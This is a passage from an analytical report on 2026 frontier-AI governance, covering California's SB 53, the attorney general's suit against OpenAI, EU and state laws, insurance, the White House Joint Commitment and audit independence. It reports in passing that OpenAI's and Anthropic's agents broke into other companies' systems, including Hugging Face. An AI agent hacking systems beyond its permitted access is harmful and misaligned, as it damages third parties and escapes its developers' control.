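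The amendments also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agent seems to have hurt nobody when it broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Such a break-in would count only if it led to a catastrophe, or if the model had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

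The next month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A firm that wanted only to avoid regulation wouldn't do this. OpenAI may have expected a stricter law anyway and wanted a say in it. But a law also makes delay less harmful to a firm, because it slows rivals down too.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. So far, the state's means of checking are limited. Developers send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers may also black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Outsiders can't be sure which models the law covers, because only the developer knows exactly how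 much computing it used. The state's technology department must consider this problem when it recommends new definitions, which are due by January 2027.

#### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Developers also face legal risks beyond SB 53's penalties. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims (Associated Press, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’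 in new lawsuit*, 2026) and of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

A court has yet to test these allegations. But if California wins, the cost could be far more than $1 million. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California public-nuisance case over lead paint. The current suit also illustrates Marchant's warning that public promises can add to a company's legal risk, because officials can compare them with what the company did.

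### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Ziosi reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If the three states' requirements stay similar, a developer can satisfy all of them with one document, just as one ISO 9000 certificate satisfied many customers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

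The European Union's AI Act goes further because it sets developers' duties instead of leaving developers to write their own. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter calls for a written framework and, with some exceptions, evaluation by independent outsiders.

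| Law | Main requirement | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with faster incident reports | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

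For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. That could outweigh the gain from releasing a model a month early, although the European Commission only gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

A company can choose whether to sign the code, but it has to obey the Act either way. Signing gives it a recognised way to show that it complies, and a company that refuses has to find another. The European Community once encouraged companies to adopt ISO 9000 in a similar way.

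The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list either. Mistral hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul, so if it now follows the European code, that would be some evidence that companies are more likely to comply when they face fines than when they have only made a promise.

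### Mandates and defences

California penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. Other states have tried rewarding companies for following a recognised standard without requiring it. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares the two approaches.

Texas encourages companies to follow a risk management framework but doesn't require it. A company accused of breaking the state's AI law has a defence if it complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar one. Only the attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence doesn't help a company that is sued for negligence.

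Colorado's original AI Act required businesses that used AI for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, to manage risks in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Businesses could use their compliance as a defence against the attorney general. Colorado replaced the act in 2026, and the working group's proposal for the new version removed the references to outside standards. Under that proposal, a company that had sought ISO/IEC 42001 certification only to satisfy Colorado would have little reason to keep it. Legal backing can therefore be a less stable incentive than it looks, especially while legislatures are still experimenting.

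Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product-liability lawsuits if they test and audit their systems "consistent with industry best practices" and disclose information about their training data, known risks and test results to the attorney general. Like Ohio's cybersecurity law, such a rule would probably attract mainly companies that already meet most of the requirements. "Industry best practices" is also a weak test for frontier models. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' frameworks fall far short of practice in older industries, so developers could earn legal protection by matching each other's low standards.

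Standards can influence a court case even when no statute mentions them. Fryc argues that following widely adopted standards, such as those of NIST and ISO, could decide most strict-liability cases, in which the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. That may be too optimistic. Trout and colleagues expected certificates to decide almost no negligence cases, and Fryc also cites cases in which meeting industry standards didn't protect a manufacturer from punitive damages. In one, the manufacturer knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it.

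Frontier developers could easily end up in that position, since their own staff often find the dangers first. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also faces a class action over the break-in. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

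### What buyers could demand

The American government has used its buying power over AI mainly for purposes other than promoting frontier safety frameworks. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its system. The order doesn't mention tests for dangerous capabilities.

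Federal purchasing could weaken state safety rules. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so an agency could require something the state law would otherwise forbid.

A stronger rule could copy the new American policy on synthetic DNA, under which federally funded scientists must buy from certified suppliers. Agencies would buy AI only from developers whose safeguards a government body had tested. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $10 billion, 3% of it from government sales it couldn't replace. Refusing to comply would cost it $300 million a year, so it would accept an audit that cost $20 million but not a delay that cost $1 billion. A purchasing rule might therefore get developers to accept inspections, but it probably wouldn't get them to pause.

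Cloud companies have more influence over sales to businesses. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to other developers' models, and they could refuse to offer any that lacked an outside audit. Medical journals had similar power over researchers. But Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so all three would lose money by refusing these developers' models.

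### Insurers' exclusions and new policies

Insurers have responded to AI partly by refusing to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. An exclusion makes a company pay for its own AI accidents, which gives it a reason to be careful, but its insurer no longer has a reason to inspect its AI safeguards.

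New insurers are trying to sell cover together with a standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, publishes requirements for AI agents, checks them through outside audits and arranges insurance for companies that pass. This resembles the early Underwriters Laboratories, except that fire insurers had decades of claims to learn from. The new insurance mostly covers businesses that sell or use AI agents against everyday losses such as wrong answers and leaked data.

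Insuring many users of the same model is risky because they can all suffer a loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year, so the insurer should expect to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the businesses' losses are unrelated, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. But if they all use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that affects all of them, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average is the same, but a small insurer would go bankrupt in the bad year.

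AI developers' own insurance cover is small compared with the disasters their frameworks address. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion. An insurer that would pay at most $300 million has little reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so its premiums can't give a developer the right incentive to prevent the worst cases. The nuclear industry comes closer to the right incentive because its operators share the largest losses.

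### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page agreement at the White House. Some reports call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and others the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was its main drafter. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

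The companies promised internal controls on their models, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking into systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Some of the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, so this is another case of an industry responding to an alarming incident with its own scheme.

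Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

The agreement originally had no deadlines. The companies accepted some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

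| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Bring basic company standards for the controls into force | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping the agreement | January 2027 |

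LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes these deadlines as binding, while Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. The two accounts are close in practice, since LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. On the last item, the White House says only that companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

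Most of the six will probably meet the December deadlines. The steps are cheap, and it would be embarrassing to be the only company without an auditor. The promise to publish a framework after Seoul was also cheap to keep and embarrassing to break, and most signatories kept it. But hiring an auditor is evidence of a company's safety only if the auditor can see enough and report what it finds.

A White House task force oversees the agreement. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it adopted its charter in October and told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The nuclear industry's INPO was backed by a regulator that could close a plant, but the government hasn't said it would stop a developer that broke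 the agreement. Similarly, an order Trump signed in June lets developers give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but the agencies can't block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Congress may be a more serious threat to the companies. The agreement itself suggests that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Democrats will lead the Congress that meets in January 2027, but Trump opposes federal legislation and could veto it. In a September poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The next year could test whether the companies are trying to avert a law. If they are, they should do more when a bill looks likely to pass and less when it stalls.

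In December, developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports that the ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", but that it is unclear whether they bind anyone. Microsoft signed these broad principles but not the agreement that required an auditor. This fits the pattern of companies preferring promises that are hard to test, though Microsoft may have had other reasons.

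### Who chooses the auditor

Under the Joint Commitment, each company hires its own auditor. The best evidence that this can distort audits comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the true figure was 59%.

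For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, but an AI auditor's greater room for judgement probably makes the pressure to please a client more dangerous.

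Several proposals aim to make AI audits more trustworthy. In January 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing, proposed four levels of audit, ranging from short reviews with limited access to continuous checks that could detect deception by the company. Companies could then no longer describe a two-week review and a year of full access in the same way. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers, which could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

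Random assignment works best with a large pool of auditors, but frontier AI has few qualified ones, and many of them know people at the companies they would inspect. A central fund could start sooner because it needs only the companies' money and an independent body to spend it.

### The planned Standards Authority and FINRA

The AI industry may soon have a standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

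*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch the body, whose name is tentative, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee it, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

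Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Without federal oversight, the Standards Authority would lack most of what makes FINRA effective:

| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires it of most firms that deal with the public | Voluntary |
| Government oversight | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews its rules and penalties | None planned |
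| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |
| Effect of expulsion | A firm generally can't go on dealing with the public | A developer could go on selling its models |

The last row matters most because a broker that FINRA expels usually loses its business, so it will accept a large fine to avoid expulsion. An AI developer could leave the Standards Authority when a rule became expensive. The authority would therefore depend on customers, insurers or others caring whether a developer belonged.

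Government oversight also protects firms from an overbearing regulator. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. Oversight can also affect which agreements are legal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, but courts have made exceptions for some securities rules, partly because the SEC supervises them. An AI body without government supervision might therefore avoid the rule that would do most for safety, a shared limit on how fast its members move.

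### Arguments over self-regulation

Defenders of these voluntary arrangements argue mainly that companies can act faster than legislatures and understand the technology better. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological advances had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Zuckerberg called the Joint Commitment "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves some questions unanswered.

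Companies can write rules quickly but may not follow them. The chemical industry had plenty of expertise when it launched Responsible Care, yet its members' pollution fell no faster than other firms'. Expertise is a stronger reason to let companies help design the tests than to let them decide whether they passed.

Critics want penalties. Rugaber and colleagues report that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. One reply is that Congress is deadlocked, so for now the alternative to a weak agreement may be no federal rules. Legislators could also copy the agreement into law later, as American cities did with model fire codes. But the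 experiments on private regulation described earlier suggest that a voluntary scheme can make such a law less likely.

Smaller developers worry that the leading ones will write the rules for everyone else. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised this objection and accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The complaint has some force because fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $10 million audit costs 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. Cohere has an interest in lighter rules, and Stelling and colleagues gave its framework their lowest grade, but this doesn't make Gomez's argument wrong.

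SB 53 deals with the problem by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. A shared fund, with contributions in proportion to revenue, could instead pay for every developer's audit. Giving smaller companies and independent experts seats on the Standards Authority's board would answer Gomez's other objection, that the largest developers write the rules.

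Another view is that formal standards bodies should not write standards for frontier AI yet. ISO revises its standards slowly, and the European committees writing standards for the AI Act missed their original deadline of April 2025. If a committee standardised a capability test today, companies could go on being certified against it for years after it became outdated. The standard might also favour whatever is easy to document, as management-system standards do.

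This is a good argument against standardising danger thresholds, since even Anthropic and METR disagree about whether a model has crossed one. It is weaker for matters that change slowly and don't depend on what next year's models will be able to do. For example, a committee could agree on what an incident report must contain, how an auditor should disclose its ties to a client, and which parts of a test result a developer may withhold.
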